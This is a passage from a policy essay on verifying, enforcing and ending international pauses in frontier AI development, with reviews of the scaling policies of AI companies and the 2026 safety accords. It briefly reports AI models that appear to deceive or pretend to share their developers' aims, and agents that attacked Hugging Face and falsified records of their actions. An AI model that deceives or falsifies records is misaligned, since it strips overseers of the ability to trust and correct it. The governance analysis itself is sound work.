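The threat to restart works only if the cheated country would carry it out. Under Gan's figures it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. These figures assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. Above about 53%, waiting would be the better choice, and the rival might cheat because it expected no response. A government determined not to restart, however dangerously its rival behaves, therefore needs some way to punish cheating other than racing.

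The injured country also needs time to respond. Gan considers a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up in 8.6 months after one year of compliance, and in 5.7 months after two. Inspectors have to work faster as this time shrinks, and in the main example the cost of inspection exceeds the benefits of the agreement after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if inspection cost half as much, but could never begin if inspection cost twice as much.

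These dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up for illustration, and on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. If what matters is instead who first builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the leader still gets there first by restarting on schedule, even if the follower cheats throughout a 36-month pause. The effect of growing computing power is more general, and it is a reason to limit the supply of chips as well as their use. Plan A, which includes a five-year pause, would need such limits or much cheaper inspection.

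### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that governments could begin some forms of inspection immediately if they allowed access. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Interviews and whistleblower protections have also long been used in other fields.

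It is harder to check that a known data centre isn't training a forbidden model. The operator could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could repeat a sample of them on computers that both sides trust. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still run a model that answers customers' questions, but they couldn't easily be used with thousands of others to train a large one.

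Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. Building computers that two hostile governments both trust is difficult in itself. Scher and Thiergart thought physical access could often make up for missing technology, so governments that were frightened enough could start with crude, intrusive inspections. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the inspectors work for a verification authority, which might be a technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries. The inspectors would also have to check for forbidden research while companies continued to serve existing models.

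Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. Inspectors from a rival country could learn a great deal from a data centre that serves the armed forces. Gan counts only the money and labour that inspection takes, so the need for secrecy could make an agreement harder to reach than Gan's model suggests.

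Openness can also have different effects early and late in a race. According to Tan, if reliable monitoring shows that the rival is far from launching, the leader has time to be careful. But if it shows that the rival is about to launch, the slower player may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

### Penalties arranged beforehand

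If the parties have to negotiate a punishment after someone cheats, the cheat gains time and may have friends who object. It helps to agree on the penalty in advance, and for each party to hand over something valuable that it can't get back if it cheats.

Tan suggests that developers deposit money with an independent custodian before they launch, and lose it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply before any catastrophe, since afterwards there might be nobody left to collect it. In the earlier example, launching was worth −24 and waiting −40, so a certain loss of more than 16 for launching would make waiting the better choice. Making a developer count the full harm to both players would take a much larger deposit, which Tan puts at twice D. Nobody could pay that if D is the harm from global ruin.

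States could use chips as the deposit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers housing American chips in a country that Washington has little control over, while American users keep remote access. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host would need to act quickly, before a much stronger United States took them back by force.

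The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a precedent for automatic penalties. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Most international penalties require everyone to agree to act, but these would take effect if the Council did nothing. An AI agreement could similarly stop chip shipments to a party after a credible report unless the others voted to continue them. But a false report could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it.

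Finke finds two approaches to enforcement in the literature. In one, a violation leads to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, as in most treaties. In the other, the signatories hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Shared keys would solve much of the problem of stopping at the trigger, because a leading signatory that wanted to continue couldn't do so alone. But each government would have to let its main rival switch off part of its economy, and few would accept that unless they thought the alternative was disaster.

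### Reassuring the side that is behind

A laggard that stops at the trigger leaves the leader ahead, and may fear how the leader will use that advantage. In the example based on Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard would join a pause only if the harm from a catastrophe exceeded 1.8. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, that threshold would fall to about 0.97. A leader can therefore make an agreement more stable by convincing its rival that second place is tolerable.

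Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Their main concern is that a frightened rival might attack first, but a rival deciding whether to stop needs much the same reassurance. Words alone won't provide it, because an aggressive government would say the same things. Wasting money to show sincerity doesn't work either, since the aggressive government has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm and would pay as well.

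Penalties that a government faces only if it breaks its promise are more convincing, but AI could make them trivial. A country that had become overwhelmingly powerful might not care about its reputation or about sums that look enormous today. Its intentions might also change if new leaders took office or the existing ones found that domination was within reach. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, which would remove the option of striking first. This remains speculative, because rivals would have to be sure that the restriction couldn't be removed and that no unrestricted weapons existed.

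Partial reassurance may be enough, because the laggard's risk depends on several uncertain things. Suppose China thinks there is a 70% chance that AI can give one country decisive military superiority, a 70% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 60% chance that it would then use this power against China. Together these imply a risk of about 29% that the United States would use such power against China. If stronger oversight by Congress and years of steady diplomacy lowered the last figure to 40%, the risk would fall to about 20%, which might be low enough for China to join a pause it would otherwise refuse.

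### What governments need before the trigger

Inspection and penalties take time to set up, and AI development can make them impossible before anyone reaches the trigger. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all came to want to. The regime Barnett has in mind follows the institute's draft treaty.

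Barnett sorts the obstacles by how hard they are to undo. Governments that refuse inspectors can later accept them, and the political influence of AI companies can also be reversed. Governments would struggle to find chips that had spread around the world without records. They have almost no chance of withdrawing a published training method or a dangerous model that people have downloaded.

Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a model takes 100,000 chips today. After three years at the slowest rate, a developer could train an equivalent model in the same time on about 3,700 chips. At the fastest rate, one chip would be enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the point at which a control stops working for this reason its "enforcement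 breaking point". An agreement that governments could enforce today might be past that point by the time the trigger is reached.

A further problem with a trigger that depends on testing a finished model is that, according to Barnett, nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training normally produces many copies on different machines. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, so inspectors have to watch far more places once a dangerous model exists. This is another reason to leave the kind of buffer that Karnofsky wanted.

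Barnett recommends that governments find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and keep chip manufacturing in a few countries. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities and incidents, and the United States and China would start sharing information about their data centres. These measures don't commit anyone to stopping, so people who want to wait for evidence have good reason to support them.

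Barnett describes the costs as relatively small. That seems fair for counting chips and reporting incidents, but it is less clear for the proposal to limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead, which would make small companies and universities more dependent on the largest technology firms. Governments could start with the reporting requirements and delay the sales limits until they had more evidence, but chips sold in the meantime would be harder to find later.

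The parties have less freedom to delay the technical work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one promising device, a tamper-resistant processor that monitors the AI chip beside it, could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. In Gan's example, a country that starts to cheat after two years of compliance needs less than six months to catch up.

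## Agreeing on how to resume or withdraw

Before agreeing to stop, each party will want to know how the stop would end. A government that doubts the danger might accept a delay of a few years but fear a permanent ban, while one that believes in the danger might fear that its partners will grow impatient and resume before anyone knows how to make the next models safe. Both fears are reasonable if the agreement doesn't say what would justify resuming.

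Easier terms for resuming make a deal more attractive to the doubter but less attractive to the believer. Suppose the doubter values racing at 50, a stop that ends in good time at 70, and a permanent stop at 20. It will sign only if it thinks the chance of a permanent stop is below 40%. Suppose the believer values racing at −20, a stop that lasts until safety work is finished at 60, and a stop that ends too soon at −20, because the same race then starts later. It will sign on almost any terms. But if it thinks there is an even chance that the stop will end too soon, the deal is worth only 20 to it instead of 60, so it will concede much less to get it.

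### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Some agreements have time limits. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years with possible five-year extensions. Its successor, New START, ran for ten. The two governments extended it by five years shortly before it was due to lapse, and it has since expired. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound its members for about 14 years, after which any of them could end it with two years' notice and no explanation, as Japan did.

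Several other treaties let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. In practice, the member judges this for itself. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing hostile American policy, and many members still don't recognise its departure.

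AI negotiators most need a clause on how to resume development, but they have no model for one. Arms-control treaties could do without such a clause because few people thought that having fewer warheads meant giving up great benefits. Most proposals to stop AI development, by contrast, assume that it will eventually resume.

### What would show that it is safe to resume

Finke assumes an agreement that caps training compute, so resuming means raising the cap, probably in several steps. Finke judges possible restart conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition tracks the risk even when companies with money at stake try to meet it with as little effort as possible. A verifiable condition leaves no room for argument about whether it has been met. The third criterion is sovereignty, meaning that a state can still withdraw if its own view of AI changes, and the fourth is whether similar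 terms have worked before.

| Condition for resuming | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
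| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members choose a condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are Finke's own ratings. The paper ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order assumes governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would probably care more about sovereignty.

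**No stated condition** suits people who think nobody should ever build certain kinds of AI. Members could still end such a treaty by unanimous consent. Under general treaty law, a member might also be able to leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a breakthrough by a country outside the agreement could qualify.

**A fixed term** is simple, but developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the whole time preparing. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. After a five-year stop, developers would have about 1,000 times as much computing power and could resume research at 32 times their old pace, which is a strong reason to raise the cap gradually.

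**A record without incidents** seems to deserve a lower rating for accuracy. Models below the cap could behave well for years whether or not models above it are dangerous, so their record is little evidence either way. Someone who wanted the stop to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

**Expert consensus** is one way to judge progress in safety. Members could ask a council of scientists how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over, for example, the next 25 years, and resume development if the estimate is low enough. But governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, and would hesitate to let its estimate bind them. Finke suggests a narrower role for the council, in which members list specific problems in advance, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and the council decides only whether researchers have solved them. One such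 problem might be to prove that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs, although many developers think such proofs are out of reach.

**Measured progress** could replace some of this judgement. In one test of a safeguard against misuse, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to ten questions, and nobody succeeded on all ten. When the test was opened to the public, several people managed it within five days. Members would therefore have to agree on who tests and for how long, as well as on a passing score.

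For the MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest looking for several kinds of evidence together before resuming development: an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project that everyone can monitor. This should reassure people who believe the risk is serious, but those who doubt it will notice that a few determined sceptics could dispute the consensus for decades.

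### Signing now and revising later

Rivals may not need to settle all this before they sign. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) argues that an end date can make a commitment more credible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and steady coffee prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while fast-growing African producers wanted flexibility. They could hardly have agreed on a permanent division, but both sides could accept a temporary one. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that time Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

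Koremenos describes a treaty's end date as insurance in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). Without one, states that expect changing circumstances to alter their benefits may refuse to sign. Her sample of 234 treaties supports the idea that states choose limited durations when they are more uncertain, though *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting also matters.

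*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) presents a formal model of states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains. They find out by living under it, then renegotiate. This approach is less useful when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because members then struggle to tell how well it is working. The paper's main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which members first adopted for 25 years and made permanent in 1995.

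Coffee exporters could learn what they needed to know by trading under their quotas. If a quota was wrong, somebody lost money until the next round of talks. Parties to an AI agreement could also learn some things from experience, such as whether inspections work and what each of them loses by stopping. But they can't learn that way whether people could control a model above the cap, because the agreement forbids anyone to build one. Renegotiation can help answer that question only if research on permitted models reveals something about forbidden ones.

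If it does, a stop could be very valuable. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed. A 12-month joint pause in which safety research continues lowers it to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that a year of safety research removes nearly two-thirds of the danger at every later level of capability, including levels nobody has reached. They also assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top level. If the second country then goes on to reach the same level, the 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

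If the parties cannot learn about stronger models by studying the permitted ones, at the end of the stop they will have more chips but know no more about the danger threshold. They would then have reason to extend the stop only if they expected to learn more from a different kind of research, or if they preferred never to learn where the threshold is.

Even useful research may take longer than a pause allows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a country whose lead lets it pause for 12 months. The country would need 17.2 months of learning under one set of assumptions, and 35.5 under another, to keep the risk below an agreed maximum after resuming. Pausing earlier doesn't solve this, because researchers learn less from weaker models and some of the knowledge fades. A joint stop can last longer than one country's lead, but negotiators who fix its length at the start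 may still misjudge how much time is needed.

### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends stopping for five years without first setting the conditions for restarting. A new organisation would draw up those conditions during the stop, and they would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the organisation's members couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the stop by two years or end it.

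The idea comes from the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to research but not to cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. AI develops too fast for limits to come second, so Finke would impose them on the first day and leave only the conditions for lifting them to be agreed later.

*Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's legal guide to making deals before advanced AI arrives, gives similar advice. People can write a rule for every outcome only if they can list the outcomes. If they can't, they can agree to be bound by decisions made later, with more knowledge, and set standards now that limit those decisions. For example, an arbitrator could settle disputes, although a great power would probably insist on a veto.

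The hardest question is what happens if the members are still deadlocked after five years. Under Finke's plan, the stop appears to lapse unless they agree to extend it, so a member that wants to resume development can block the extension. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the stop has no end date. There would be a review every three years, but relaxing the main limits would require consensus on an executive council. That council starts with only the United States and China, so either could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

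When coffee exporters failed to agree, they could return to an ordinary market and try again, but AI developers who go back to racing may not get another chance to negotiate. That favours a stop that continues during a deadlock, but the doubter may refuse to sign one because it could become permanent. One compromise would be to make the two-year extension automatic but allow it only once. This would guarantee the believer seven years and give the doubter a final date. Seven years may still be too short for Scher and colleagues, who want to be ready for a halt lasting decades.

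### When a country outside the agreement nears the cap

Finke would allow members to withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The main reason is that some capable country might never sign. If there were no such country, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The four-month notice period is based on how long data centres take to build. As of April 2026, the fastest frontier data centre had taken about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one was due to take 12. Suppose a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre on January 1. It might begin training on May 1. If the United States gives notice the day construction starts, it will also be free of the cap on May 1. With a 12-month notice period, it would have to wait until the following January.

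Four months is fairly short, at about the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). It also works only if members notice the construction immediately. If they took two months to notice, the cap would bind the United States until July 1, two months after the outsider might have begun training. Better monitoring of countries outside the agreement would make a longer notice period safer.

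If China tries diplomacy first and gives notice only in March, the cap will bind it until July, two months longer than the United States. It therefore has a reason to give notice in January as a precaution, and so does every other member. One member's withdrawal could end the agreement even if most members wanted to keep it. Negotiators could remove this pressure by letting every member leave on the same day as the first one, so that nobody loses time by waiting.

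That would give the members until May to deal with the outsider. They could cut off its chip supply, or offer it access to their models if it signed. If this worked, the United States could cancel its notice, as North Korea did in 1993 after first announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it failed, the members could raise the cap slightly for everyone, which would keep them ahead of the outsider while inspections continued. Either outcome would be safer than letting the agreement collapse.

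An outsider that trains a model at the cap has done only what every member is already allowed to do. The new danger comes from whoever exceeds the cap. If the United States responds by training a much larger model, it may cross the danger threshold before the outsider comes close. Staying ahead may matter for military reasons, but it doesn't protect anyone from a system that nobody can control. A withdrawal clause could therefore require evidence that the outsider intends to exceed the cap, and limit how far above the cap a departing member may go in response.

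Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. The remaining members could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against it if it tried to build superintelligence. They could do the same to a country that had never signed, so its progress would be a reason to act against it rather than to leave the agreement.

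These terms would deter withdrawal, but they might also deter countries from joining. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives up more by accepting a costly exit, because it could later have used its new power to get better terms. A member that finds the exit blocked might also cheat instead of leaving. In Gan's example, a follower that starts advancing after two years of compliance catches up in 5.7 months. If it gives four months' notice and keeps to the cap until the notice ends, the others have almost ten months to respond, but if it starts in secret, they have 5.7 months minus the time they take to notice. Strict exit terms therefore depend on inspectors who can catch cheating quickly.

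## How stopping points set in advance have fared

Since 2023, several AI companies have set stopping points for themselves, but rival developers have never agreed on a level at which all of them will stop. Anthropic's stopping points are among the oldest, and the company rewrote them after it could see what keeping to them would involve.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time in ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed some ability to act on its own.

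Each level came with standards for security and safeguards. If Anthropic became able to build a more capable model before it could meet the standards for that model, it would pause training or delay the release until it met them. It would also repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, so that it would notice a threshold before passing it. This was an if-then commitment with a buffer, much like the one Karnofsky described for the Carnegie Endowment a year later.

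The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A revision in October 2024 also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the American government to regulate. METR had suggested a similar clause when it introduced the idea of such policies. Its version would have required a company using the clause to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

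Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time in January 2025, wrote in a February 2026 essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that it did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to stop any work.

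Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving help they should refuse. Researchers gave priority to classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, largely because the policy created pressure for them. Deploying the classifiers took work from many teams with other priorities, and a written company-wide goal made it easier to get their help. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth so much effort.

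The history of the security standard is less reassuring, because Anthropic narrowed it about a week before turning on the protections. The standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out the change. Karnofsky said that people at Anthropic had understood the standard differently, and that stopping sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may well be true, but a company can always avoid failing a standard if it can rewrite it just before it applies.

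### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

The next level was much harder to prepare for. People at Anthropic generally took the policy to mean that ASL-4 or ASL-5 models would need protection against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that level of security in time without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect was similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either while its rivals carried on.

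He led version 3 of the policy, which came out in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and more outside review. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. But the leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic may seldom have much of a lead.

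Karnofsky also gave reasons for the change besides competition. AI changes quickly, and a company that has bound itself to the wrong measure may have to neglect a better one. Staff who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its wording and ignore its purpose. He also felt that the consequences of reaching ASL-4 were distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models, much as opponents of waiting had predicted.

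He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. METR wrote its clause on the assumption that a company could point to a clear danger and persuade governments to act. But nine months after turning on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial.

Suppose a company must stop once it puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, while governments will act only at 50%. If each alarming study takes nine months and triples the odds of danger, it would take three in a row, or more than two years, to get from 5% to above 50%. During that time the company would have stopped alone, and most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

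Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into triage, because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Critics who want binding promises don't trust companies to do the right thing when it would hurt their business, and Anthropic abandoned its promise once it could see that happening.

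Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He and METR wanted to push companies to build safeguards, try out measures that regulators might later require, and spread a common understanding of the risks. None of this required an unbreakable promise. He accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for this. The misunderstanding matters because a rival or regulator reading the policy in 2023 couldn't have known which parts its designers considered secondary.

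A joint agreement would have dealt with one of the reasons for retreating, since Anthropic wouldn't have been stopping alone, though Karnofsky thought it implausible that the others would join. It wouldn't have solved the problem of the grey zone, or of a standard that nobody could meet in time. If all the leading companies had promised to have ASL-4 security before building ASL-4 models, they would have faced the same choice between a very long pause and a new promise. The promise would also have been harder to change, because each company would have needed the others' consent. That difficulty is useful if the standard is right but harmful if it is wrong. This suggests that a first joint agreement should rely more on limits that the parties already know how to meet, such as a cap on computing power, than on safeguards that somebody still has to invent.

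### What companies do if a rival goes ahead

The other leading companies have also made their promises depend on each other. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. At the "high" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the "critical" level, it must also have them during development, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards would be.

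One of the critical levels concerns AI that improves AI. A model reaches it by matching a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. The second test is easier to measure, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. By the time a company has seen several months of progress at that pace, it could have gone through several generations of models.

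The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with high or critical capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind's original framework, published in May 2024, said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or add other measures to keep the model below the dangerous level. A February 2025 revision described some of the protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google DeepMind's own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

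These clauses make the most sense for misuse. If 100 people want help with a biological weapon and a rival's model will help all of them, OpenAI can't protect anybody by refusing. The clauses make much less sense for models that might escape control, because each model adds to the danger. If two companies each run a 10% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%. If one company stops and the other carries on, the chance falls to 10%.

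The clauses also let each company decide for itself whether a rival's actions release it from its promise. Several companies could relax their safeguards one after another, each responding to the last. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival limits how far it would go, but that limit depends on the least careful company. An advance agreement could require a shared inspector to confirm that one party had broken its promise before the others were free to respond.

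### What the Seoul signatories delivered

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The companies were American, European, Chinese, South Korean and Emirati, which makes the commitments the broadest attempt so far to have rivals set stopping points. Each company promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

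By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, by METR's count. This is real progress, because very few companies had anything similar before 2023. The frameworks share a format, but each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them without asking anyone. The commitments included no inspectors and no penalty for publishing late or not at all.

Some advocates of an immediate pause in AI development argue that companies have already passed the limits most people would have chosen in advance. They imagine a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI ever appeared to deceive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close to it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified a few of the records of their actions. These advocates conclude that companies should act as though they had signed the commitment, and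 pause at least until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and companies have put them in place.

Nobody signed such a commitment in 2020, and people may have good reasons for worrying less about a behaviour after they have studied it. A small lie in a laboratory test can be harmless. Supporters of the argument answer that a trigger should take effect when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof. They add that people get used to alarming behaviour when it arrives gradually, so it helps to have a written record of what they once thought would justify stopping. Anthropic's experience shows that a record isn't enough if the company that wrote it can replace it.

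Like many real triggers, the imaginary one also lacks a workable restart condition, because safety researchers might never agree on the right safeguards.

### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, democratic countries would help their companies coordinate, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work there.

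The call got a warmer reception from his rivals than such calls usually do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also said development needed to slow. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea," said OpenAI would admit them too, and welcomed the idea of federal safety standards. None of the three named a level at which they would stop.

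Of the international agreements he thought possible, Amodei expected a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, to be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. He argued that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this with Cold War limits on missiles that left each side with a deterrent.

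On September 29, Amodei and Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and give a board committee oversight of all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

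The accord creates no new legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the signatories' existing practices matched it. Under the accord, each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. An auditor could therefore find that every company was following its own rules even if all of them were moving too fast.

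The hotline with China came out of Xi Jinping's state visit the same month. It is the only one of these measures that involves both of the states most likely to lead. It is for reporting incidents, and steps to set it up don't commit either government to stop anything. It could still help with an early stage of an agreement, because a government that already has a channel for warnings will lose less time in an emergency. Washington and Moscow made a comparable arrangement in 1971 while they were negotiating limits on nuclear weapons, agreeing to notify each other of accidents that might detonate one.

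The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, comes closest to mentioning a stop. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. The text lists restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as examples, but sets no conditions for using them. A company could therefore keep its promise by building a way to shut down its models and never using it. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments and companies agree to share information about serious incidents and early signs of harm.

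The list of signatories was still changing when governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and dropping the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also added a mention of verification to the urgent priorities. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

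Anthropic then took a more costly step on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, after raising a record $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic calls this wait experimental and would extend the training delay if necessary.

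| Measure | Does it name a trigger for stopping? | Does it bind more than one party? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September plan | No | No, though OpenAI said it would copy the first step | Partly, through the evaluators |
| White House accord | No | Six companies signed, but voluntarily | Partly, through each company's auditor |
| US–China hotline | No | It would involve two governments | They would learn only what each side reported |
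| Paris Call | No | Governments and companies signed, without penalties | Only where developers accept evaluation |
| Anthropic's training delay | No public one | No | Perhaps, by evaluators inside the company |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes, finishing a model that advances the frontier | No | Perhaps, but Anthropic says which models count |

The two measures that hold back work are both unilateral, and none of those involving several parties does. This is unsurprising because a company can decide to wait six weeks without persuading anybody, while a text that many parties must sign tends to include only what the least willing will accept. No rivals have yet made a joint promise to stop, so there is little evidence on whether they would keep one.

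The training delay also had a different cause from those set out in the 2023 policy. Amodei says that no incident prompted it, and that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security than it had. So the company stopped because its leaders thought it wise at the time, without reaching a threshold announced years before. People who prefer judgement to fixed rules can fairly cite this as support. But rivals couldn't have relied on the delay beforehand, and they can't tell what would make Anthropic do it again.

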